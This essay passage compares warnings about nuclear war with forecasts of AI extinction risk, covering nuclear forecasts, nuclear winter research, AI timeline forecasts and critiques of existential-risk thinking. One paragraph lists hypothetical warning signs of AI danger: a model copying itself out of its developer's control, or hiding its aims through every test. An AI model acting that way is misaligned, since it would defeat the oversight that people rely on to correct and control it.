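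In the cases described here, officials seem to have listened to scientists mostly when the advice was to build. The scientists' clearest success was the 1939 letter to Roosevelt, which Szilard drafted for Einstein and which helped start the American bomb programme. Scientists who later objected from within the system failed to stop anything. The government rejected Franck's advice, filed away Szilard's petition and overruled Oppenheimer's committee.

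Insiders did better at making the weapons safer. In *Command and Control* (2013), Eric Schlosser describes how Bob Peurifoy, an engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, spent much of the 1970s and 1980s pressing the armed forces to fit devices that would prevent accidental explosions. He eventually succeeded, despite long resistance over cost. This kind of influence matters more for AI than for the bomb, because people who worry about misalignment mainly fear an accident. But Hubinger says that Anthropic does not know how to prevent such an accident, whereas Peurifoy knew how to prevent the ones he feared.

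Scientists had more political effect once they could speak in public. After the war, veterans of the project lobbied Congress for civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress approved in 1946. Beard and Bronson report that the *Bulletin*'s founders saw public pressure as the key to making politicians act responsibly. But people listened to these campaigners because they had built the bomb, just as reporters listened to Coxon because he had trained the models. The nuclear record therefore gives some support to working inside for a time and then speaking freely, but very little to staying and keeping quiet.

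The historical record cannot show whether careful people should join an AI company. There are only a few cases, and nobody knows what would have happened if Oppenheimer had refused to run Los Alamos or if 100 physicists had left with Rotblat. Insiders who quietly prevent a disaster may also leave no record. AI evaluators could provide better evidence if one of them reports a serious danger and the company has to decide whether to release the model anyway.

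## Were the nuclear warnings accurate, and what does their record say about AI forecasts?

The people who warned about the bomb made two separate predictions, that a nuclear war was likely and that it would kill everyone. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but this doesn't settle whether either prediction was right, because likely events sometimes fail to happen and nobody has seen what a large nuclear war would do. Later evidence supports the first prediction more than the second. Historians have learned of more narrow escapes than the public knew about at the time, while most researchers have come to doubt that a war would leave no survivors.

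### Forecasts with a deadline

Many of the predictions are too vague to check. According to Andrén, Jaspers thought in 1956 that annihilation was the most likely outcome, but gave no date. Bertrand Russell was more specific. In 1950 he wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, the century would end in one of three ways: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. UnHerd (2021) points out that none of these happened. Russell had left out the possibility that rival states would keep their weapons and go on quarrelling without ever using them. His exception for the unforeseeable also made his prediction hard to refute, since it could cover almost any other outcome.

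In June 1952 he put the odds of another world war at "six to four on", a probability of 60 per cent, according to a short newspaper report, Press' *Prospects of Peace* (1952). His reason was that people could not go on year after year without making a mistake. He set no deadline, so no number of years without one could prove him wrong.

The novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, made a bolder forecast in a December 1960 speech, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He said that if governments failed to agree on stopping nuclear tests and the arms race accelerated, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within at most six years, and some of those bombs would go off within at most ten. He called this a certainty, arguing that if enough countries make enough weapons, some will explode through accident, folly or madness.

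China tested its first bomb in 1964, but no nuclear weapon exploded by accident or in war between 1960 and the end of 1970. The closest events were two American bomber crashes, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, in which the ordinary explosives inside hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium. Snow could have replied that his condition was never met, because the main powers agreed to the test-ban treaty of 1963, but the arms race accelerated anyway and the world's stock of warheads nearly doubled during the 1960s. His statistical argument holds only over an unlimited time, and only if the yearly risk doesn't keep falling, so it gave him no reason to choose ten years rather than 200.

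Officials also overestimated the danger. Beard and Bronson cite a 1963 memo in which the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy to expect at least eight new nuclear powers within ten years. Only China and Israel built weapons in that time. The forecasters who named a date all expected the danger to grow faster than it did, but the sample is small and people remember alarming forecasts better than dull ones.

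### Where the 61 per cent comes from

A missed deadline shows that a forecaster was too confident about timing, but the danger may still have been large. Beard and Bronson cite Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013), which considered three ways a nuclear war could have started and put the chance of one between 1945 and 2011 at 61 per cent.

One was a crisis that leaders deliberately escalated. For the Cuban missile crisis, Lundgren averaged Kennedy's estimate, between one in three and even, with the 1 per cent reportedly given by his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. He then lowered the result because no war had followed, and assumed that all the other crises together were as dangerous as one more Cuba. Another way was a false alarm or accident that somebody mistook for an attack. The last was a conventional world war that turned nuclear. He put the chances at about 13, 44 and 19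 per cent. The chance of avoiding all three is the product of the chances of avoiding each, so the chance of a war is

1 − (0.87 × 0.56 × 0.81) = 0.61.

Solving (1 − p)⁶⁶ = 0.39 gives a yearly risk p of about 1.4 per cent. Lundgren assigns the risk to the 44 years of the Cold War, which makes it 2.1 per cent for each of those years.

Lundgren's 61 per cent estimate includes the possibility that crises and alarms could have come more often, or at worse moments, than they did. He gets 44 per cent when he counts only those that happened and leaves out conventional war. Both figures depend on guesses, such as an even chance that a major military provocation during a crisis would lead to nuclear war. When he halved or doubled ten of his assumptions, he got 16 per cent with every change in the optimistic direction and 95 per cent with every change in the pessimistic one.

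Lundgren's estimate of the risk of war by mishap during the Cold War also depends heavily on one man's decision. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system, misled by sunlight, reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence. Lundgren counts the incident as a case in which the Soviet system mistook a mishap for an attack, because its procedures required Petrov to report an attack. Leaving the incident out lowers the estimate from 35 per cent to 15. Someone who thinks Petrov was simply doing his job well could reasonably prefer the lower figure.

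### How much does survival prove?

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war is some evidence that the yearly risk is low. The table shows how likely a run that long would be if the risk had been the same every year.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 1.4 per cent | 32 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 1.6 per cent |
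| 20 per cent | about 1 in 70 million |

Snow's forecast implies a risk of around 20 per cent a year, which is not believable. But the years without a nuclear war are only weak evidence for a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent over one of 1 per cent. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now favour the lower by only about two to one. The difference between the two risks matters a great deal in practice. Hellman argues that even estimates accurate only to within a factor of 10 or 100 are useful, because a failure rate for deterrence of 1 in 100 million a year would be acceptable, whereas at 1 per cent a year a war within a child's lifetime would be more likely than not.

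Near misses are another reason to doubt that the absence of nuclear war shows the danger was small. During the Cuban crisis, the commander of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear weapon at what he took to be attacking American ships, but a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, overruled him. Beard and Bronson note that the incident was largely unknown until 2002. They date it to 1963, but the crisis took place in October 1962 (McMaster University, *your attention might well be directed to the burglars*). Long after he retired, McNamara said that Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been "lucky as well as wise" (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012).

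It is hard to say how lucky the world was to avoid nuclear war. Lundgren describes a list of 20 American mishaps compiled by Alan Phillips, a radiologist and campaigner against nuclear weapons. Phillips guessed that there had been about as many on the Soviet side, and that each might have had a 1 per cent chance of starting a war, or even 10 per cent. If each of the 40 mishaps had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of avoiding war in all of them was 67 per cent. At 10 per cent each, it was only 1.5 per cent. Survival therefore counts heavily against the higher guess, and a long list of alarms that people caught in time may show both that the checks were needed and that they were working.

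Nobody can observe their own extinction, either, so people who look back will always find a history without one, however dangerous it was. This reasoning is related to Leslie's doomsday argument, but it applies only to wars that kill everyone. If a war in 1962 had killed two billion of the three billion people then alive, the survivors would have remembered it. Anyone who thinks a nuclear war would leave many survivors therefore has to treat the 81 years without one as fairly ordinary evidence.

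Warnings may also prevent what they predict. Snow wanted his forecast to fail, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said in 2000 that scientists' models of the climate after a nuclear war had been a great stimulus to act. Any forecaster whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim that the warning helped prevent it, so the claim needs evidence that the warning changed someone's decision. Gorbachev's remark is such evidence, though politicians' memories of their own motives are not very reliable.

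### Would it have killed everyone?

In the early 1950s, people feared radioactivity. In a passage printed in the German journal APuZ (1954), Einstein warned that if work on the hydrogen bomb succeeded, it would become technically possible to poison the atmosphere and so destroy all life on Earth. Beard and Torres trace the scientific basis of this fear to Hermann Muller, who discovered that radiation causes mutations and later signed the 1955 manifesto. Leo Szilard described a weapon that would make the problem much worse, a hydrogen bomb with a cobalt jacket. The explosion would turn the cobalt into a form that stays dangerous for decades, losing half its radioactivity about every five years.

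Ordinary fallout fades much faster than radioactive cobalt. As a rule of thumb, its radiation drops to a tenth each time its age increases sevenfold. After two days it is about a hundredth as strong as it was one hour after the explosion, and after two weeks about a thousandth. It could still kill enormous numbers of people, but many of those outside the worst areas could survive by staying under cover for a few weeks. Cobalt fallout would stay dangerous for longer than people could stay in most shelters. But no country is known to have built a cobalt bomb, and covering the whole planet with a lethal dose would take a huge amount of material.

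In 1983 soot replaced fallout as the main reason to expect extinction. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated in *Science* that burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out and it would block sunlight. In their main case, temperatures in the middle of the continents fell to between −15 and −25°C. They called the result nuclear winter. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had doubted that a nuclear war could end the species, changed his mind. Beard and Bronson quote him as reporting that his group "could not exclude" extinction, since scattered survivors might be unable to rebuild their numbers and die out over decades or centuries. This claim, like the manifesto's, was that extinction was possible, which is much weaker than predicting it.

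The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out winds and the heat stored in the oceans. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a fuller model, which showed much milder cooling, and judged the apocalyptic version extremely improbable. In 1991 Sagan publicly warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. The smoke stayed low, its effects were mostly regional, and he later admitted the mistake.

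Some estimates have risen since then. Lundgren notes that research in the 1980s suggested the cooling would last a year or two, while more recent work suggests ten years or more. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, and one between India and Pakistan more than two billion. They assumed that countries would stop trading food, but in their models a few, including Australia, could still feed themselves.

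The National Academies reviewed the subject for the US Congress in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own and left out fallout. It criticised many older studies for assuming wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, which no longer exist in such numbers. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, compared with 4,400 in Xia's worst case. The committee thought that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well, but know much less about how modern cities burn and how people would react to the shock. These uncertainties build up at each step, so in its view nobody can put precise figures on the consequences of a given war.

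Most researchers now expect mass death from a large nuclear war and treat extinction as a remote possibility. If five billion people starved, about three billion would remain, and even a war that killed 99 per cent would leave 80 million. Humanity would die out only if every surviving group did, including those in the places the war had damaged least. The gradual extinction Ehrlich described remains possible, but it would require further disasters, such as new epidemics or the loss of farming.

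On this evidence, the manifesto holds up quite well, because it said only that a war might put an end to the human race. Russell, its main author, was less accurate when he dropped that qualification. In *1967*, an essay he left unpublished, he wrote that modern weapons made it "practically certain" that the next serious war would exterminate humanity, and that all competent authorities admitted this. They had not said so in 1955, and research since then has mostly contradicted his prediction.

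### How AI came to rank above the bomb

In 2002, Bostrom ranked nuclear war above badly programmed superintelligence. Ord's *The Precipice* reversed that order in 2020, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from misaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war.

Doubts that nuclear war would cause extinction explain much of the change. At Lundgren's average of 1.4 per cent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is 76 per cent. Combined with Ord's 1 in 1,000, that implies only about one such war in 760 would lead to an existential catastrophe. Ord need not accept Lundgren's rate, but even at a tenth of that rate, the bomb would outrank AI if every nuclear war ended humanity.

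This explains why nuclear war came to be seen as a smaller extinction risk, but the case for ranking AI higher needed a separate argument. A nuclear war stops when the weapons run out or the governments collapse, and the soot eventually settles. A superintelligence that had a reason to kill people could keep looking for survivors, even in remote places such as Australia. People dispute whether anyone will build such a machine, but a few remote communities would protect humanity much less against it than against nuclear war.

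In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions, estimated several risks up to 2100. The results, published in 2023, distinguish extinction from catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity.

| Median estimate, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that risk |
|---|---|---|
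| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Extinction through AI | 0.4% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. A government that mainly wants to prevent mass death could accept these estimates and still spend more on reducing the risk from nuclear weapons than the risk from AI.

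In a larger survey in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers about the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer to the main question was 5 per cent. Because the question covered more than extinction, this figure is not directly comparable with the tournament's. The researchers know how AI systems work, but most have no forecasting record, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond.

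### What would count as a failed AI forecast?

Some current forecasts about AI are much easier to check than Russell's. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

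The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected slower progress than the AI Futures Project did. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens during the century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. That milestone looks easier than beating the top experts, yet the panel's dates for it were about 20 years later than the project's date for beating the top experts, so at least one of these forecasts is probably badly wrong. The panel answered in April and May, before some of the progress that the project took into account. The project relied mainly on an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at one company.

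If 2027 ends without an AI that can replace the best researchers, and nobody has slowed development much, the project's main forecast will have failed. Its percentages will take longer to judge, because an event with a 65 per cent chance still fails to happen about one time in three. Forecasters use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result, with the result counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 65 per cent scores 0.12 if the event happens and 0.42 if it does not. Snow's certainty would score 1, the worst possible, because the event he predicted did not happen. Over many questions, the score favours people whose probabilities match how often events happen.

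Snow's example also shows why the project should say now what it would count as a substantial slowdown. Otherwise it could cite a modest new regulation to excuse a wrong forecast, much as one could cite the 1963 treaty to excuse Snow's. Even a correct forecast of AI's abilities would establish only part of the AI risk argument. Snow, for example, correctly predicted that China would soon have the bomb but was wrong about the explosions.

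Forecasts of extinction are harder to judge. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, or a little over 1 per cent a year. Lundgren found about the same annual rate for nuclear war, a far less severe outcome. Survival to 2036 would not prove Hubinger wrong, because he thought it more likely than extinction, and nobody would be left to check his forecast if humanity died out.

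Forecasters can get around part of this problem by predicting the steps that would come first. For nuclear war, where forecasters can't start from the rate of similar past events as they usually would, Scoblic and Mandel (2022) recommend setting out the different paths to war and estimating how likely the events along each one are. For AI, such events might include a model that copies itself out of its developer's control, or one that hides its aims through every test a company runs. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent should be willing to say which of these events to expect, and by when. If AI became far more capable and none of them occurred, that person should lower the estimate.

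Stating a probability fixes one fault of the older warnings. Readers could easily have missed Russell's move from "might" to "practically certain" over 12 years, but a move from 20 per cent to 95 would have been obvious. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) adds that an overall estimate could in theory help policymakers decide how much money and political effort to spend on reducing a risk. But stating a number does not make up for missing evidence. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction through AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

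Research on fallout, smoke and harvests eventually lowered the estimated risk of extinction from nuclear war. Scientists could check that research against bomb tests, volcanic eruptions and burning oil wells, without a war. They have no comparable way to check claims about superintelligence, so current estimates for AI could be too high or too low, and nobody can use the nuclear record to work out how much to correct them.

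## Who is left out when thinkers speak for all humanity?

Anyone who estimates the chance of human extinction gives one figure for the whole species. The philosophers of the bomb also wrote about humanity as a single "we" that had built the weapon, could not imagine what it would do, and might die of it. Extinction would kill everyone, but most people had no part in building the bomb. Governments' uranium mining and weapons tests harmed some of them even without a third world war.

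### Near the mines and the test sites

In February 1946, Commodore Ben Wyatt of the US Navy asked the 167 people of Bikini atoll to leave so that the United States could test atomic bombs there. He told them it was "for the good of mankind and to end all world wars". They moved to another atoll, where they nearly starved, and later to the island of Kili. Some went home around 1970, after officials had declared Bikini safe, but had to leave again in 1978 because the local food had given them too much radioactive caesium.

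The 1954 hydrogen bomb test that sickened the Japanese fishermen also dropped fallout on the people of Rongelap, and the Americans took two days to evacuate them. The United Nations had entrusted the Marshall Islands to the United States. In April 1954, Marshall Islanders petitioned the UN to stop the tests, but it let them continue.

Fifteen months later, the Russell-Einstein Manifesto presented its signatories as "members of the species Man". It mentioned the fishermen, who had been in newspapers everywhere, but not the islanders. The islanders had asked for less than the manifesto, which demanded that governments renounce war, and the test-ban treaty of 1963 partly met their request.

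Beard and Bronson describe a wider pattern of "nuclear colonialism", in which Indigenous people lost land to test sites and worked for low wages mining and refining uranium, which seriously harmed their health. Many of the American miners were Navajo. Officials began studying uranium miners' health in 1950 but did not warn them about the radiation. Frank Gilliland and colleagues reported in 2000 that of 94 Navajo men who developed lung cancer between 1969 and 1993, 63 had mined uranium. Judging the nuclear age only by whether a nuclear war broke out leaves these men out.

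The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, tens of thousands of them Korean, had trouble being heard. American occupation officials censored reports about the bombings until 1949, and the Japanese government gave survivors no special medical care until 1957. Many hid their past because employers and prospective in-laws feared radiation sickness. Western philosophers mostly wrote about the two cities as a sign of what might happen to everyone else.

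Günther Anders was a partial exception. He travelled to Japan in 1958, met survivors and published a diary of the visit. But he later titled his collected writings on the subject *Hiroshima is Everywhere*. With that title he asked readers elsewhere to feel threatened, which made the city a symbol again. His idea of guilt without intention has a similar weakness, because he had little to say about people who were both contributors and victims. A Navajo miner who did not know what the uranium was for had helped to make the bomb, much as Eatherly had helped to drop it, but the miner was also one of its victims.

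### Hughes and King

Within two weeks of Hiroshima, the poet Langston Hughes raised the question of race in his column for the *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper. A character in the column suggests that the Americans had not used the bomb on Germany because Germans were white. According to Beard and Bronson, many people shared Hughes's view that racism had played an important part in Truman's decision to use the bomb, and feared that the United States would keep the weapon for use against people who were not white.

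Germany surrendered two months before the first bomb was ready, which weakens the comparison with Japan but does not show that race was irrelevant. In a Gallup poll of December 1944, 13 per cent of Americans wanted to kill all the Japanese after the war, and a public with such feelings was unlikely to object to the bombing of Japanese cities.

Martin Luther King Jr. also connected the bomb to racism, but he spoke for humanity as a whole. He said more than once that it made no sense to integrate schools without caring whether there would be a world to integrate. In his last speech, on 3 April 1968, he said the choice was no longer between violence and nonviolence; it was "nonviolence or nonexistence". King thought the threat of extinction was forcing people to deal with problems they had only talked about before, and he saw the danger to everyone as a reason to end injustice without delay.

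### "Mere ripples"

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed disasters that people had learned to live with, including Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical leak, both world wars, the Black Death and AIDS. He granted that they were tragic for the people immediately affected, but wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they had not greatly changed total human suffering or determined the species' long-term fate.

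The claim about suffering is defensible as arithmetic, since the Second World War killed about 80 million people, fewer than one in 1,000 of everyone ever born. The claim about humanity's fate is much weaker, because the same war produced the Manhattan Project, which by Bostrom's own account created the first man-made existential risk.

Bostrom also mentions that "several Indian nations" were annihilated. By his definitions, genocide does to a people what an existential catastrophe would do to humanity. He argues that people find existential risks hard to take seriously because they have never witnessed an existential catastrophe. Nobody consulted the descendants of those nations, who know something close to one.

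*Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, is the fullest criticism of the field from inside. Both worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that study these risks. The paper argues that a small group built its own values into the definition of existential risk: transhumanism, a strong priority for the distant future, and a form of utilitarianism that adds up everyone's well-being. It cites one survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and another of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of whom were men. The field's main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors pay for much of the work.

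Ord writes that once "we" have steered humanity to safety, "we" will have time to think about its future. Cremer and Kemp ask who this "we" is. Someone who hopes to overcome human biology sees slower technological progress as a danger, while someone who fears what engineers will build sees it as a relief. Cremer and Kemp suspect that hopes of overcoming human biology also affect policy, since Ord recommended research on making advanced AI safe over delaying or stopping its development.

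Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. They also expect most people to agree that extinction is bad, so their objection is strongest against the wider idea of lost potential. Their suspicion about policy has held up less well. Yudkowsky came out of the same movement and shares many of its hopes, but he and Soares now want governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

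### Eugenics and the hope of something better than humans

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres trace the field's ideas further back. The abstract on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work people can, to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, among them transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Jaiswal (2025) explains in a summary of their paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that they find the old discriminatory attitudes still common in these circles, for example in a preoccupation with IQ.

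Fear of human extinction has a historical link to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", warned in a 1936 lecture that without eugenics "humanity will gradually destroy itself". Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, quotes this warning and describes a speech in New York soon after Hiroshima in which Huxley suggested dropping atomic bombs on the polar regions to melt the ice and give the world a more pleasant climate. He apparently did not consult people on low-lying coasts, who would have been at risk of flooding. Harper also criticises Moynihan's history of the idea of extinction for never using the word "eugenics", but does not accuse today's researchers of being villains, and calls one of Torres's attacks on Bostrom hyperbolic.

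But an argument can be sound even if it grew out of disreputable ideas. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in a magazine close to effective altruism, Brennan adds that Torres treats people who accept one of the seven TESCREAL ideas as if they accepted them all. The label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks people will die if AI is delayed. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions that outsiders may not notice, such as that minds descended from humanity should spread to the stars. But many people worry about AI without believing that.

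Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on the ancestry of ideas. Engineers can test a bridge or a medical scanner because they know what it is for. In Jaiswal's summary, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so they want developers to build tools with defined uses instead. Many people who fear extinction could agree with that.

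### What the critics' opponents reply

An extinction would kill the powerless along with everyone else. Nearly 80 per cent of the world's roughly eight billion people live in Asia and Africa, while most leading AI companies are in a few American and Chinese cities. If those companies are endangering everyone, they are imposing a risk on billions of people who will get little of the profit. Concern for justice is therefore a reason to take the danger seriously. But this argument covers only the deaths of people now alive, not the loss of Bostrom's posthuman future.

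Others deny that people must choose between present and future harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI already poses risks, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks in response why people shouldn't care about both. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms are connected, because AI's current effects on politics and society could make other catastrophes more likely. For example, governments whose citizens cannot agree on basic facts may handle a nuclear crisis badly.

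Beard (2023), in *Afterword*, describes a third wave of researchers in the field who study global injustice and how failures spread between connected systems, as well as particular hazards. But Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They did not review books and blog posts, where much of the debate takes place, so the debate as a whole may neglect these subjects less than their review suggests.

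Focusing on "present harms" can also leave people out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on AI and the global South, argues that neither talk of utopia and doom nor the usual list of immediate harms describes what poorer countries face. One of its examples is the misinformation that was already spreading in Kenya before chatbots.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

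*Nature* and other critics claim that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms such as biased decisions and false information. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do in the first experiment, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter in the second, and all of these in the third.

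The table shows how the news items about catastrophe changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the last column shows whether each result held up after they corrected for this.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
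| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Only the drop of 0.42 supports the critics. It did not recur in the third study, which was larger but had no British participants. People there also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read. Reading about extinction therefore does not seem to make people care less about bias or lost jobs, at least right afterwards.

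But a person giving these ratings can score two dangers nine out of ten each, whereas a minister with one bill to introduce or a foundation with one grant to award has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at policy and found little support for the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In 2024, for instance, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but anyone can check the examples. The examples show that politicians still deal with present harms,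 but not whether they would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Funding is uneven. By December 2021, according to Cremer and Kemp, the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential. Gebru's institute started that month with $3.7 million. The gap does not prove that fear of extinction distracts from present harms, because donors who fear extinction might otherwise have paid for malaria nets rather than research on biased algorithms. Finding out would require tracing what particular funders and legislators gave up to focus on extinction.

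### Who may decide?

During the war, very few people could decide anything about the bomb. Truman learned the details of the project only after he became president. In January 1947 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and a handful of ministers decided to build a British bomb without telling the full cabinet. Parliament heard about it more than a year later, and until then voters could not object because they did not know about the decision.

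People now hear far more about the dangers of AI, often from the companies building it, but this does not give them a say over those dangers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that firms such as Google, Meta and Microsoft became dominant by amassing data, computing power and money that no newcomer could match. Their executives answer mainly to shareholders. Governments can overrule them, but a Kenyan has no say in American or Chinese policy, just as the Marshall Islanders had no vote in American elections.

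Requiring everyone's consent would not work, because a single refusal could block any new technology, or any halt to one. Letting whoever sees the danger most clearly decide also has problems. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that respect for national sovereignty is no legitimate excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. That is reasonable if a country is about to endanger everyone else. But Commodore Wyatt also appealed to the good of mankind, and people who act on humanity's behalf can be mistaken about the danger or careless about whom they harm in removing it.

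Cremer and Kemp want the public to deliberate about which risks are worth taking. One way to do this would be to choose people by lot, which would avoid the narrowness they criticise. An assembly of 1,000 people drawn at random from the whole world would include about 40 Americans and nearly 800 people from Asia and Africa. But governments and companies could ignore its advice, and its members would need experts, some of them company employees, to explain the technology. Even a fair vote would not always protect a minority, and an assembly chosen this way in 1946 might still have voted to move 167 people off Bikini.
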